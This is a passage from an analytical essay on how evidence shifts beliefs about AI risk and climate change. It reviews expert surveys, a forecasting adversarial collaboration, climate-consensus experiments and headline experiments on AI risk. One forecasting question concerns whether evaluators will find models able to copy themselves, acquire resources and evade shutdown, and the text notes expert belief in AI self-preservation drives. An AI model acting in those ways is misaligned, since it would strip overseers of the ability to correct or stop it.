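The few safety researchers in the sample may also account for most of the correlation. They make up about 9 per cent of it, and their average on the "overstated" statement is about 1.45 standard deviations below everyone else's. Suppose they are also 1.75 standard deviations more familiar with instrumental convergence, and that familiarity has no relation to doubt within either group. The correlation across the whole sample would then be

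−0.09 × 0.91 × 1.45 × 1.75 ≈ −0.21.

The 1.75 is a guess, though not an unreasonable one for people on a safety fellowship, and the result is close to the −0.23 that Field found. In that case, reading about instrumental convergence would not change anyone's doubt.

Experts can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Fifty-one per cent of them agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI, which is a large part of what "instrumental convergence" means, although most of the experts hardly knew the phrase. The most worried participants were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning concepts, so if a correlation with familiarity were enough to show that ignorance of safety research causes doubt, it would also be enough to show that ignorance of machine learning causes worry.

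### A reading experiment with experts

A better test is to give people the arguments and see whether they change their minds, which Field also tried. He assigned each participant at random to one of four readings:

- *Myths and Moonshine*, in which the AI researcher Stuart Russell summarises the fear that AI systems will have the wrong goals
- *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, Bill Joy's warning about several technologies
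- *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of the near future
- a *WIRED* article about blocking malicious uses of AI, which mentions neither AGI nor existential risk and served as the baseline

Participants rated the nine statements before and after reading. Afterward, they agreed slightly less that catastrophic risks are overstated and slightly more that researchers should be concerned. Neither change was large enough to rule out chance, and Field reports the same for the other statements. Participants found Russell's text the most convincing, but it did not change their beliefs measurably more than the other texts did.

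Field takes this as support for the idea that experts have robust world views and may be defensive about them. The experiment was too small to show that. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 0.75 points, an experiment of this size would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a text's effect only if the text shifted people by about 0.6 of a point more than the *WIRED* article did, which few five-minute readings do.

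Some participants also gave reasons for not changing their views. One complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another objected to extending trends on a graph into the future. These criticisms of the evidence may be their real reasons or only excuses, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran a project with 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds.

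Eleven of the 22 participants were sceptics. Nine of these were "superforecasters", generalists with excellent forecasting records, and two were subject experts. The other eleven participants were worried about AI, and most were safety researchers or generalists who knew the field well. The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse that kept either the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

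The sceptics read a series of essays making the case for concern and questioned specialists from organisations including Google DeepMind. Participants also argued online and in video calls, where they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

Afterwards, the sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. The sceptics had little to do with the fall. Six worried participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

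Each side could state the other's best arguments well. Sceptics listed instrumental convergence among the arguments for concern, for example, and still weren't persuaded. This suggests that unfamiliarity didn't explain their doubt, and it is better evidence on that question than Field's correlations. But the project had recruited these sceptics from an earlier forecasting tournament because they gave very low forecasts and defended them well. An AI researcher who has never considered the subject might be much easier to persuade.

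### Questions chosen to change minds

The project looked for "cruxes", meaning questions whose answers would change people's forecasts. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas. Every two weeks the staff turned about 11 of the best into precise questions, nearly all of which were due to be answered by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four.

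For each crux C, participants estimated how likely it was to come true, and how likely the catastrophe U would be if it did. The researchers then worked out how likely each person must think the catastrophe if C did not come true:

P(U | not C) = (P(U) − P(C) × P(U | C)) / (1 − P(C))

A good crux has to be uncertain as well as important. If an event would terrify someone but has almost no chance of happening, they will probably learn nothing from watching for it.

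The most promising question for reducing disagreement was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade being switched off. Two participants with the aliases Blake and Yael show how it works:

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (worried) | Gap in points |
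|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that testers find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | – |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if testers find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if testers do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The gap widens if testers find the abilities, because Yael's forecast rises much more than Blake's, and narrows only if they don't. With a compromise probability of 22 per cent, the expected gap is about 21.7 points, one point less than before. Rosenberg and colleagues, who use a logarithmic measure of disagreement, put the reduction at 1.2 points, or about 5 per cent.

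Even this small narrowing depends on whose probabilities one uses. The expected gap is still 22.7 points with Yael's 31.5 per cent, but falls to 20.9 with Blake's 15 per cent. This follows from the martingale property that Dorst discusses, because Yael cannot expect the answer to lower their own forecast on average, and Blake's forecast hardly changes. The two forecasts will converge only if Blake is closer to the truth about what testers will find.

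### What would move each side

The median forecasts for some other events show how differently the groups treated the same evidence. Each pair of percentages gives the risk of catastrophe by 2100 if the event happens and if it doesn't.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics' risk | Worried group's risk |
|---|---|---|
| Testers find the dangerous abilities above | 1.0% / 0.10% | 25% / 23% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 1.0% / 0.02% | 28% / 17% |
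| At least three of five named safety researchers halve their estimates | 0.10% / 0.10% | 6% / 32% |
| Experts chosen by the worried group agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 0.10% / 0.10% | 2% / 24% |
| AI kills large and growing numbers of people in two events | 1.3% / 0.10% | 17% / 23% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 0.10% / 0.10% | 25% / 25% |

The first row comes close to measuring evidence transfer. If testers found dangerous abilities, that would support the existence and attribution claims, and the median sceptic would raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe tenfold. The increase is tiny in percentage points, and the median sceptic thought there was only a 1 per cent chance that testers would find such abilities.

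Evidence of other harms would change beliefs about extinction less. In the project's data files, which the institute published as *adversarial-collab*, one participant put the risk of catastrophe at 3 per cent and would keep that estimate after a cyber breach that killed or injured 100 people. This person could accept that AI does serious harm without thinking extinction more likely.

Two deadly AI events would lower the worried group's median forecast. A disaster small enough to survive might frighten governments into acting. But when the same group had answered a ten-minute version of the question, such events raised the median to 37 per cent. Even after an hour's thought, individual answers ranged from 6 to 90 per cent. All of these numbers should be treated with caution.

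Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If safety researchers became much less worried, the worried group would become much less worried too, but the median sceptic's view wouldn't change. This question was the most likely to widen the disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants took a change of mind as a sign of persuasive new evidence, and didn't mean they would simply follow their peers. If so, each side doubts that whatever convinces the other would be good evidence.

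These results all concern what people think they would do. The worried participants mostly said that new AI policies would have little effect on their forecasts, yet three of them lowered their forecasts during the project because AI was getting policy attention. People may be poor judges of how one of their beliefs depends on another.

### What remained

Calling the eleven doubters "sceptics" hides how much danger they accepted. The disagreement depended heavily on which outcome the researchers asked about:

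| Outcome | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI causes extinction, a halved population or very low well-being, before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| One of the outcomes in the row above, within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The worried group's forecast is over 160 times the sceptics' in the top row, about five times in the third row and only one-third higher in the last row. Both groups also gave a chance of about 90 per cent that AI will outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) led its account of the project with the finding about the next 1,000 years. These sceptics believe the existence claim but doubt that the harm will come this century or that it will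 be total. Their median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the worried group.

The remaining disagreement seems to come from each side's starting assumptions. Sceptics thought, as Shermer argues, that many separate things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while the worried group thought that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. Sceptics also distrusted long theoretical arguments. Blake said, "Whenever theory hits reality, reality usually overwhelms theory." The worried group replied that past experience is a poor guide to something as new as smarter-than-human AI.

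Background views like these can lead people to draw opposite conclusions from the same news, as Jern and colleagues' theory predicts. The researchers asked what participants would think if the world economy grew by more than 15 per cent in a single year before 2070. Ten of the 22 said this would raise the risk of catastrophe, eight said it would lower it and four said it would make no difference. Some saw such growth as a sign that people had learned to control powerful AI, and others as a sign that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous. Sceptics and believers each disagreed among themselves on this.

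A forecasting question can settle only some kinds of disagreement. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, sorts the arguments of AI "doomers" and "boomers" on a popular podcast into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. METR's findings could settle a disagreement about a factual premise, but they would do much less to resolve one about whether complex systems can be controlled or how much risk is acceptable.

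Most of the project's questions run until 2030. An incident such as the Hugging Face break-in is relevant to the question about dangerous abilities but doesn't answer it, because testers would have to conclude that models have all three abilities. Once the questions are answered, one side may turn out to have forecast the 2020s better. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how far to trust that side's forecasts for 2100. A good record over seven years is some evidence of good judgement, but they know of no evidence that anyone can forecast technology well over most of a century.

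## Experiments and panel studies on climate and political beliefs

The participants in the forecasting project could only guess how new evidence would change their minds. Experiments can measure such changes by giving randomly chosen people information about one claim, then checking whether their other beliefs change more than those of people who didn't receive it. Climate researchers and political scientists have run several such experiments. The important details of each are which belief the information was about, which other beliefs the researchers measured, and how much those changed.

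### Telling people that scientists agree

The best-known climate experiments test the "gateway belief model". According to the model, people who learn that nearly all climate scientists agree about human-caused climate change first correct their estimate of that agreement. They then become surer that the climate is changing and that humans are responsible, worry more, and finally support more action. Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015) tested this in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, using an online survey of 1,104 Americans. Participants answered on scales from 0 to 100 before and after the treatment groups saw one of 11 versions of the message that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree.

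The message raised people's average estimate of scientific agreement by 12.8 points, but everything else moved much less. In the researchers' statistical model, each extra point of perceived agreement went with 0.12 points more belief that climate change is happening, 0.15 points more belief that humans cause it and about 0.10 points more worry (direct and indirect paths combined). A 12.8-point increase therefore corresponds to rises of about 1.5, 1.9 and 1.3 points out of 100.

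In *The “Gateway Belief” illusion* (2017), the legal scholar Dan Kahan reanalysed the data and objected that people who saw the message did not differ significantly from the control group in their beliefs about climate change or support for action. Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach replied in *Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?* that the message did directly influence key beliefs, and pointed to a much larger replication.

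van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach (2019), in *The Gateway Belief Model*, report that replication in full. Half of 6,301 Americans read one sentence: "97% of climate scientists have concluded that human-caused global warming is happening". The other half sorted words. To hide the purpose, the researchers also asked about drunk driving, the Apple Watch and *Star Wars*.

| Belief (scale) | Rise with message | Rise without it | Cohen's d | Difference relative to spread of opinion |
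|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists agree (0–100) | 16.81 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Warming is happening (1–7) | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Humans cause it (1–7) | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Worry (1–7) | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Support for action (1–7) | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

Cohen's d here is the difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation of people's changes. The last column divides the same difference by the standard deviation of their opinions, which is a better guide to how far the message moved people along the range from doubter to believer. The message moved them very little, except in their estimate of what scientists think.

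All five differences are statistically significant, so the effects are probably real, but Kahan's objection to the first study can still be right. Researchers need about 800 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.14, and the 2015 study had 1,104 people in total, in groups of unequal size. It found no significant difference, which is the expected result even if the message had exactly the effect that the replication found.

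Worry also rose by 0.18 points in the control group, whose members had only sorted words, perhaps because the survey had reminded them of global warming. Without this group, the study would have overestimated the message's effect on worry almost threefold.

The sentence says both that warming is happening and that humans cause it, so readers who became surer of both may just have accepted what they read, rather than letting evidence for one claim change their belief in the other. Worry, which the sentence doesn't mention, is the closest outcome to severity, but the difference in worry was a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale, and readers weren't asked how bad the effects would be.

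The message did not drive political groups further apart. Conservatives raised their estimates of scientific agreement more than liberals did, though they started lower (62 against 76 per cent) and had more room to rise. For the other beliefs, the effect did not differ reliably by ideology. Cook and Lewandowsky had fitted a network to American data, and it predicted that the strongest supporters of free markets would become less convinced. Van der Linden and colleagues treat that result as an exception. In a preregistered Chinese replication, also called *The Gateway Belief Model* (2025), people who felt less affected by global warming were more likely to change their estimates.

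### What mediation analysis can prove

The word "gateway" implies that the message works by changing people's estimate of the consensus, which then changes their other beliefs. To test this, van der Linden and colleagues used mediation analysis, which splits an effect into the paths it might have taken. The strength of a path is the product of its steps. In the replication, the standardised paths from the message to worry were:

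- through perceived consensus alone: 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.040
- through perceived consensus and then belief that warming is happening: 0.40 × 0.13 × 0.07 ≈ 0.004
- through perceived consensus and then belief in a human cause: 0.40 × 0.22 × 0.10 ≈ 0.009

About three-quarters of the estimated effect on worry therefore does not come through beliefs about whether climate change exists and what causes it. Even if the gateway model is correct, becoming surer of those two claims added very little to people's worry.

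There are good reasons not to fully accept a result from mediation analysis. Coppock and Green (2022), in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, explain that the method depends on assumptions nobody can verify. Researchers must have the causal order right, and the intermediate belief must vary as if at random within each group. Randomly assigning the message does not ensure the second condition.

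Suppose half the readers trust the sentence about scientists and half don't. Those who trust it raise their estimate of the consensus by 30 points and their belief in warming by 0.24. The others raise their estimate by 2 points and don't change their belief. The average increases would be 16 points and 0.12, close to the real ones. In a mediation analysis, the higher estimate would appear to cause the stronger belief, because the people whose estimate rose most would also be those whose belief rose most. But trust could have produced both changes separately, because a reader who trusts the sentence has reason to accept everything in it.

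Van der Linden and colleagues defend their analysis by noting that it examined changes within each person, not just differences between people. This rules out some alternative explanations, such as long-standing political views that make a person score high on everything, but it doesn't rule out differences in how people respond to the message.

Kerr and Wilson (2018) instead used a panel study, in which researchers question the same people more than once. They used a cross-lagged analysis to test whether people's perception of the consensus predicted their later climate beliefs, after controlling for their earlier beliefs. According to a summary by Skeptical Science, a website that answers climate misinformation, it did not predict later beliefs in New Zealand. Van der Linden and Leiserowitz replied in *Perceptions of scientific consensus predict later beliefs* that Kerr and Wilson had mischaracterised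 the model, and they presented evidence for the opposite result.

Neither result would settle the matter. The panel had 356 college students, which gave it an 80 per cent chance of detecting a partial correlation of about 0.15 but a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. A panel study also tests something different from an experiment. If someone has known for years that scientists agree, that knowledge may have had its full effect before the first interview. And if perceived consensus did predict later belief, a third factor, such as growing trust in science, could explain it. Van der Linden and colleagues report that Kerr and Wilson themselves found in a separate experiment that consensus messages increased people's agreement with scientists.

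The effect extends beyond climate, and the Cambridge Social Decision-Making Lab's *Gateway Belief Model* page lists applications to vaccines, genetically modified food and Brexit. It would be hard to repeat for AI because there is no consensus comparable to the 97 per cent figure for climate. An accurate message might be that between 38 and 51 per cent of AI researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. This could alarm someone who thought the idea was science fiction and reassure someone who thought most experts expected the worst. Other experts would dispute any stronger claim of agreement, and van der Linden and colleagues cite research in which consensus messages were less persuasive when contested.

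### Changing the remedy

Campbell and Kay's experiments on solution aversion kept the evidence about the problem the same and changed only the remedy. In their climate experiment, as Duke Today describes it, participants read that temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century and then considered a policy response. When the policy was a carbon tax or other regulation, 22 per cent of Republicans accepted that temperatures would rise at least that much. When it relied on the free market, for instance through green technology, 55 per cent did. Democrats' answers didn't depend on the policy.

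The statement was a forecast of how much warming to expect, so the remedy affected belief about the size of the problem. That belief is closer to the severity claim than to the attribution claim.

The 33-point gap is far larger than the effects of the consensus message, but much less certain. The experiments had between 120 and 188 participants each. If about 30 Republicans saw each policy, the 95 per cent margin of error on the gap would be roughly 23 points either way. Campbell and Kay said that larger samples and more specific methods would give a clearer picture.

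Their last study looked for the same effect among supporters of gun control. Bangor Daily News' *Why free marketeers don't accept climate science* (2014) reports that liberals were much more concerned about violent intruders after reading that gun control would reduce such violence than after reading that gun control would increase it. This isn't clear evidence about belief, because people may express more concern about a problem when doing so helps a policy they like, even if they don't think the problem is more common.

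Solution aversion could carry over to AI, but only where people already have feelings about the remedy. A carbon tax was a familiar partisan issue in 2014. Most people have probably never considered whether developers of frontier models should need a licence, so a text proposing that requirement might have little effect on how dangerous they believe AI is. A proposal to pause AI development is more likely to affect that belief, since Democrats and Republicans already disagree about how fast development should go.

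### Reading two conflicting articles

People who follow the AI debate usually see warnings and dismissals together. Corner, Whitmarsh and Xenias (2012) studied the same situation with climate change in *Uncertainty, scepticism and attitudes towards climate change*. They gave 173 psychology students at Cardiff University two invented newspaper editorials, one arguing that climate change was real and serious and the other dismissing it. Some students read a pair about the science, and others read a pair about politics and morality. All the students rated 17 sceptical statements on a scale from −2 to +2 before and after reading.

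Students found the editorial closer to their existing views more convincing, a pattern psychologists call biased assimilation. On a scale from −2 to +2, the less sceptical half rated the editorial accepting climate change at 0.45 for convincingness and the dismissive one at −0.36. The more sceptical half rated them at 0.01 and 0.46.

Yet both halves became slightly more sceptical rather than moving apart, and the overall average rose from −0.24 to −0.16. When the researchers asked students whether their views had changed, the less sceptical half said they had become a little more convinced about climate change, and the sceptical half said they had become less convinced. A survey that relied on these self-reports would have found polarisation, although the before-and-after answers showed none.

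Two features of the design weaken the result. All the students read a pair of editorials, so no control group could show whether answering the same 17 statements twice would have shifted the average by itself. Corner and colleagues also split the students into halves using their first set of answers. Extreme scores are partly due to chance, so people who have them tend to score closer to the middle next time. The scale's alpha of 0.92 implies that chance accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation, so the gap between the halves, 1.04 points at the start, should have shrunk by about 0.08 if nobody had changed their mind. That shrinkage would have hidden a real divergence of the same size.

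Students' agreement changed on only a few statements. After seeing two sources contradict each other, they were more inclined to say that experts disagree and that the evidence is unreliable, which largely describes what they had just seen. But they also agreed more with "I do not believe climate change is a real problem". Their doubt about the evidence had apparently extended to whether climate change exists, although the sceptical editorial may have persuaded some of them directly.

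AI coverage could have a similar effect, making readers a little less sure of everything without dividing them. But AI experts do disagree, so becoming less sure is often the right response to hearing about their disagreement, whereas the Cardiff editorials gave a false picture of disagreement among climate scientists. Biased assimilation requires an existing opinion, so it should be weaker among people who have only just started to think about AI.

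### Weather as evidence

Events can also change people's beliefs, but people first have to decide what an event is evidence of. December 2010 was the UK's second-coldest December in 350 years. In *Public perception of cold weather events*, Capstick and Pidgeon (2013) asked 500 people there how they interpreted the cold. Thirty-nine per cent agreed that the cold winter suggested climate change may now be a reality, and 14 per cent agreed that it suggested climate change may not be happening. For the pattern of cold winters in recent years, the figures were 45 and 16 per cent.

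Of 41 newspaper articles that commented on the link between the cold and climate change, 18 treated the cold as consistent with climate change and 18 as inconsistent with it. Capstick and Pidgeon suggest that people saw the cold as one more example of strange or extreme weather, which many of them expected climate change to bring.

The share of Britons who denied climate change rose from 4 per cent in 2005 to 15 per cent in 2010. A minority of 14 per cent would be large enough to account for that rise, so cold winters could still explain it. But when 118 people explained why their views had changed, only one said that the cold was evidence against climate change.

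Sceptics were much more likely to see the cold as evidence against climate change. The standardised coefficient was 0.70, which is very large for survey research. Part of this association may arise because the two survey measures ask nearly the same thing. Someone who agrees that "the evidence for climate change is unreliable" has almost committed themselves to agreeing that a cold winter suggests climate change may not be happening. Capstick and Pidgeon assume that scepticism shaped how people interpreted the weather, but they accept that for some people the weather may have caused the scepticism.

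Researchers have also studied whether living through a disaster makes people more worried about its supposed cause. In *Attribution matters*, Ogunbode and colleagues (2019) analysed a survey taken after the British floods of winter 2013–14. Experiencing the floods was associated with feeling more threatened by climate change only among people who blamed climate change for them. In *Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support across the world*, Cologna and colleagues (2025) compared about 72,000 people in 68 countries. People who linked extreme weather to climate change supported climate policies more, but exposure to most kinds of extreme weather did not predict support.

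People decide for themselves what to blame for an event, and those who already fear climate change are more likely to blame it. Greater concern among people who blame climate change therefore doesn't show that attribution turns experience into concern. Suppose a flood hits 100 people and changes nobody's mind. Fifty are believers whose worry is 6 out of 7, and 40 of them blame climate change. The other fifty are doubters whose worry is 3, and 10 of them blame it. Average worry is then 5.4 among those who blame climate change and 3.6 among those who don't, even though blaming it had no effect on worry.

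The British finding is harder to explain in this way, because it depends on whether people had been through the flood as well as on what they blamed for it. But people who believe in climate change might be more easily alarmed by a flood, whatever they think caused it. A convincing test would be to give a random half of a flooded town's residents a scientific analysis of how much climate change had contributed to the flood, and then compare their worry with that of the other half.

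If attribution does work this way, AI incidents should raise fear of AI mainly among people who blame the AI system. The pattern could be weaker than it is for floods, because people who don't blame the AI system may still blame the humans involved, who could do more harm with more capable systems. An incident could therefore raise their fear of AI too, whereas people who call a flood natural would not have the same reason to become more afraid of climate change.

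### Moving one attitude and measuring its neighbours

Coppock and Green test dynamic constraint more directly than any of the climate studies do. Their reasoning depends on the fact that an experiment can count against transfer more easily than it can prove it. If a text changes two attitudes, we can't be sure that one changed the other, because the text may have affected both directly. The consensus message has this problem. But if a text clearly changes one attitude and not a related one, then changing the first probably doesn't change the second.

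Coppock and Green ran their first study on two online samples of the public, from the platforms MTurk and Lucid, and on an "elite" sample of congressional staff, journalists, political professionals and financial workers. Participants read one of four published opinion pieces or none. Each piece argued for a libertarian position on a different subject: transport spending, a flat tax, veterans' health care or Wall Street regulation. All four complained about wasteful or meddling government. Everyone then answered four questions on each subject. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

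| Sample | People | Correlation of answers within a subject | Correlation across subjects | Effect on the piece's own subject | Effect on the other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTurk | 3,001 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.004 |
| Elite | 2,181 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Lucid | 2,524 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.245 | −0.02 |

The pieces changed minds about their own subjects, and part of the change lasted at least a month. They had no measurable effect on views about other subjects. Of 144 estimated effects on those views, nine were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about seven. *Errata On Coppock and Green (2022)* puts the average effect on other subjects at −1.7 per cent of the effect on the piece's own subject, correcting the article's figure of 1.4 per cent. The 95 per cent interval runs from −8 to 6 per cent. A fifth piece, about climate change, produced similar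 results.

The surprising result is from the elite sample, because its members' opinions on different subjects were correlated, yet changing one opinion did not change the others. This result is also less precise, with an interval from about −26 to 26 per cent. In the worked model of the three AI claims, a 10-point rise in belief that AI is dangerous raised belief in catastrophe by 1.25 points, or 12.5 per cent as much. The elite results can't exclude a link that strong.

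One could fairly object that these subjects have little to do with one another, since someone can consistently think that the government runs railways badly and regulates banks too lightly. Coppock and Green therefore tested more closely related subjects. They asked people whether employers should have the right to refuse to hire gay men and lesbians, and described the employers to a random half as having "deeply held religious convictions". This raised agreement by 0.44 points on a seven-point scale among 1,087 people, and by 0.41 among 2,954 in a replication. It had no clear effect on answers to four later questions about same-sex marriage and public prayer, although answers to all five questions correlated at about 0.3 to 0.7.

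Their third study is the most relevant to AI, because it starts with a belief about a fact. It repeats an experiment by Trump and White (2018), who showed people graphs of American income inequality. Stretching the vertical axis made the increase look dramatic, and the share of people who believed that inequality had risen went up by 26 percentage points in the original and 23 in the replication. If people connect inequality with unfairness, their faith in the economic system should have fallen. It fell by 0.18 standard deviations in the original and 0.07 in the replication, but neither fall was statistically significant.

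Coppock and Green call these effects small and close to zero, but their figures don't rule out larger ones. Both falls are in the predicted direction, and weighting them by their precision gives a combined fall of 0.10, with a 95 per cent interval from a fall of 0.21 to a rise of 0.01. The graph also changed the answers about inequality of only about a quarter of people. If those people account for the whole fall, their faith in the system dropped by about 0.4 standard deviations on average, which would be substantial. The data are consistent with a drop of that size and also with no transfer.

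An average near zero can also hide transfer when people's beliefs move in opposite directions. In the worked model, news that a danger was real but came from a faulty set-up made doubters more afraid of catastrophe and firm believers less afraid. In a sample with both groups, these changes could cancel out. Coppock and Green raise the related possibility that the people who changed their minds most easily had the least connected beliefs.

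Some experiments do find transfer. Coppock and Green cite one in which doorstep conversations about transgender rights also changed opinions on gay rights. In the Niskanen Center's *How we connect our political beliefs*, the psychologist Mark Brandt argues that ideas may be connected differently in one person's mind than they are across society. If so, researchers who use survey correlations to choose "related" attitudes may be testing for transfer between the wrong ones. Researchers studying AI could first ask people whether the danger, if real, would probably be catastrophic, and expect transfer mainly among those who say yes.

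The three AI claims are more closely related than separate subjects such as railways and banks. They are more like the four questions asked about a single subject. Answers to those questions mostly moved together after people read a piece on the subject, even in the Lucid sample, where they correlated at only 0.12. But each piece may have addressed several of the questions at once. A text that gave evidence only for the existence claim would be a harder test of whether belief in the other claims also changes.

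Coppock and Green also found that pointing out a contradiction can make people's opinions more consistent. They took people who wanted smaller government but more spending on education, or the reverse, and pointed out the contradiction to a random half. Among those who wanted smaller government, this reduced support for spending in five other areas by 0.17 on a scale from −1 to 1 in the first sample and by 0.15 in the second. Coppock and Green suspect that politicians and activists hold consistent opinions because other people keep criticising them for inconsistent ones. Few members of the public have probably faced such criticism over AI. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous but has never considered how dangerous may be comfortable holding inconsistent views about it until somebody asks how they fit together.

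## Experiments on AI risk beliefs

Coppock and Green's method of changing one attitude and then measuring others could be used just as well for AI risk. Experiments on AI warnings have mostly tested other things, such as whether warnings persuade people or whether one kind of warning distracts from another. But several changed one belief about AI and measured a second, so their results give some idea of whether evidence on one claim changes belief in the others.

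### Catastrophe headlines and present harms

Critics say extinction warnings distract people from harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation. If so, evidence for the severity claim should lower belief in more ordinary dangers. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online experiments that tested this with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Half the participants in the second experiment were British, and everyone else was American.

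Participants read five headlines with short opening texts, either all about catastrophe, all about present harms or all about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' texts would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing certain outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how significant their impact would be, though only Study 3 included all these questions. The table gives the effects of the catastrophe headlines.

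| Belief | Study and scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause catastrophe | 1 (1–5) | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 (1–5) | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 (1–10) | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI can cause present harms | 1 (1–5) | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 (1–5) | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 (1–10) | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Present harms are likely | 2 (1–10) | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 (1–10) | +0.07 | 0.71 |
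| Present harms would have a large impact | 2 (1–10) | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 (1–10) | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The adjustment accounts for the number of hypotheses tested, since some results would otherwise look significant by chance. Belief that AI could cause a catastrophe rose by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. The result was less certain on the ten-point version of the question.

Six of the seven estimates for present harms are positive, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that catastrophe headlines distract people from those harms. The exception is a fall of 0.42 in perceived impact, which just missed significance after adjustment. This may be a contrast effect, in which reading about human extinction makes biased software seem less important but no less common. However, Hoes and Gilardi found a slight rise when they repeated the question in Study 3. The 95 per cent intervals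 implied by that study's p-values exclude falls of more than about 0.2 points in each of the three ten-point ratings of present harms. Catastrophe headlines may slightly reduce some readers' concern about present harms, but a large reduction is very unlikely.

This result is about individuals who have just read a few headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI as human, points out that extinction narratives could still draw funding, expertise and regulators' attention away from present harms. Unlike a survey respondent, a government office with a fixed budget has to choose between dangers.

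A blog post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, cites the finding to support a stronger claim, that people who worry about one AI danger usually worry more about others. Only Study 1 clearly supports this claim, with a 0.18-point rise in the belief that AI can cause present harms. Even there, evidence on one claim may not have changed belief in another. The control group read nothing about AI, so the headlines may just have reminded the other participants of bad news they already knew.

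The capability question also makes the main result harder to interpret. Participants judged how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each outcome, and Hoes and Gilardi recognised after Study 1 that this wording might conflate likelihood with impact. They added separate questions, but all the effects they report on belief in catastrophe come from the combined question. A participant who came to think AI was more powerful, but no more likely to kill anyone, could have given the same answers.

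The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* quotes Gilardi as saying that respondents are "much more worried about present risks". More precisely, they rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe and about equal to it in impact. The likelihood question covered only the next ten years, so a person who expects a severe catastrophe in 2050 would have rated it as unlikely only because of its timing.

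In one factor analysis, catastrophic and present risks formed separate factors, whereas the Clearer Thinking researchers found one dominant factor behind 16 concerns about AI. Both results can be right, because two factors can be distinct and still strongly correlated.

### Whether present harms raise belief in catastrophe

Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about AI catastrophe did not reduce belief in present harms. Their result doesn't show whether evidence of present harms makes people believe more in catastrophe, because the headlines changed belief in catastrophe first. Evidence of present harms could have a strong effect on that belief or none.

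The experiments did produce data on this second question, since one group read only about present harms and then rated catastrophic risks too. The article plots this group's average ratings in Study 3 but reports no test of the difference. Hoes and Gilardi's data are public on the Harvard Dataverse, so other researchers could run the test.

Finding no effect of headlines about biased hiring software on the ten-point catastrophe rating would be only weak evidence against transfer. Judging by the p-value for that rating, Study 3 had at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect only if it was about 0.4 points or more. Even the headlines about catastrophe moved the rating by just 0.31 points, and the hiring headlines would presumably move it less.

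There is also a mathematical reason to expect a smaller effect in this direction. In the worked model, P(E) was 0.60 and P(S) was 0.075. Because S implies E, learning S for certain would raise P(E) to 1, a rise of 40 points. Learning E for certain raises P(S) only to 0.125, a rise of 5 points. The proportional rise is two-thirds in both cases, as Bayes' rule requires:

P(S | E) / P(S) = P(E | S) / P(E) = 1.67

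An experiment that measures changes in belief in points will therefore detect the effect of evidence about severity on belief in existence much more easily than the reverse, even if participants update perfectly.

### Making the case for extinction in person

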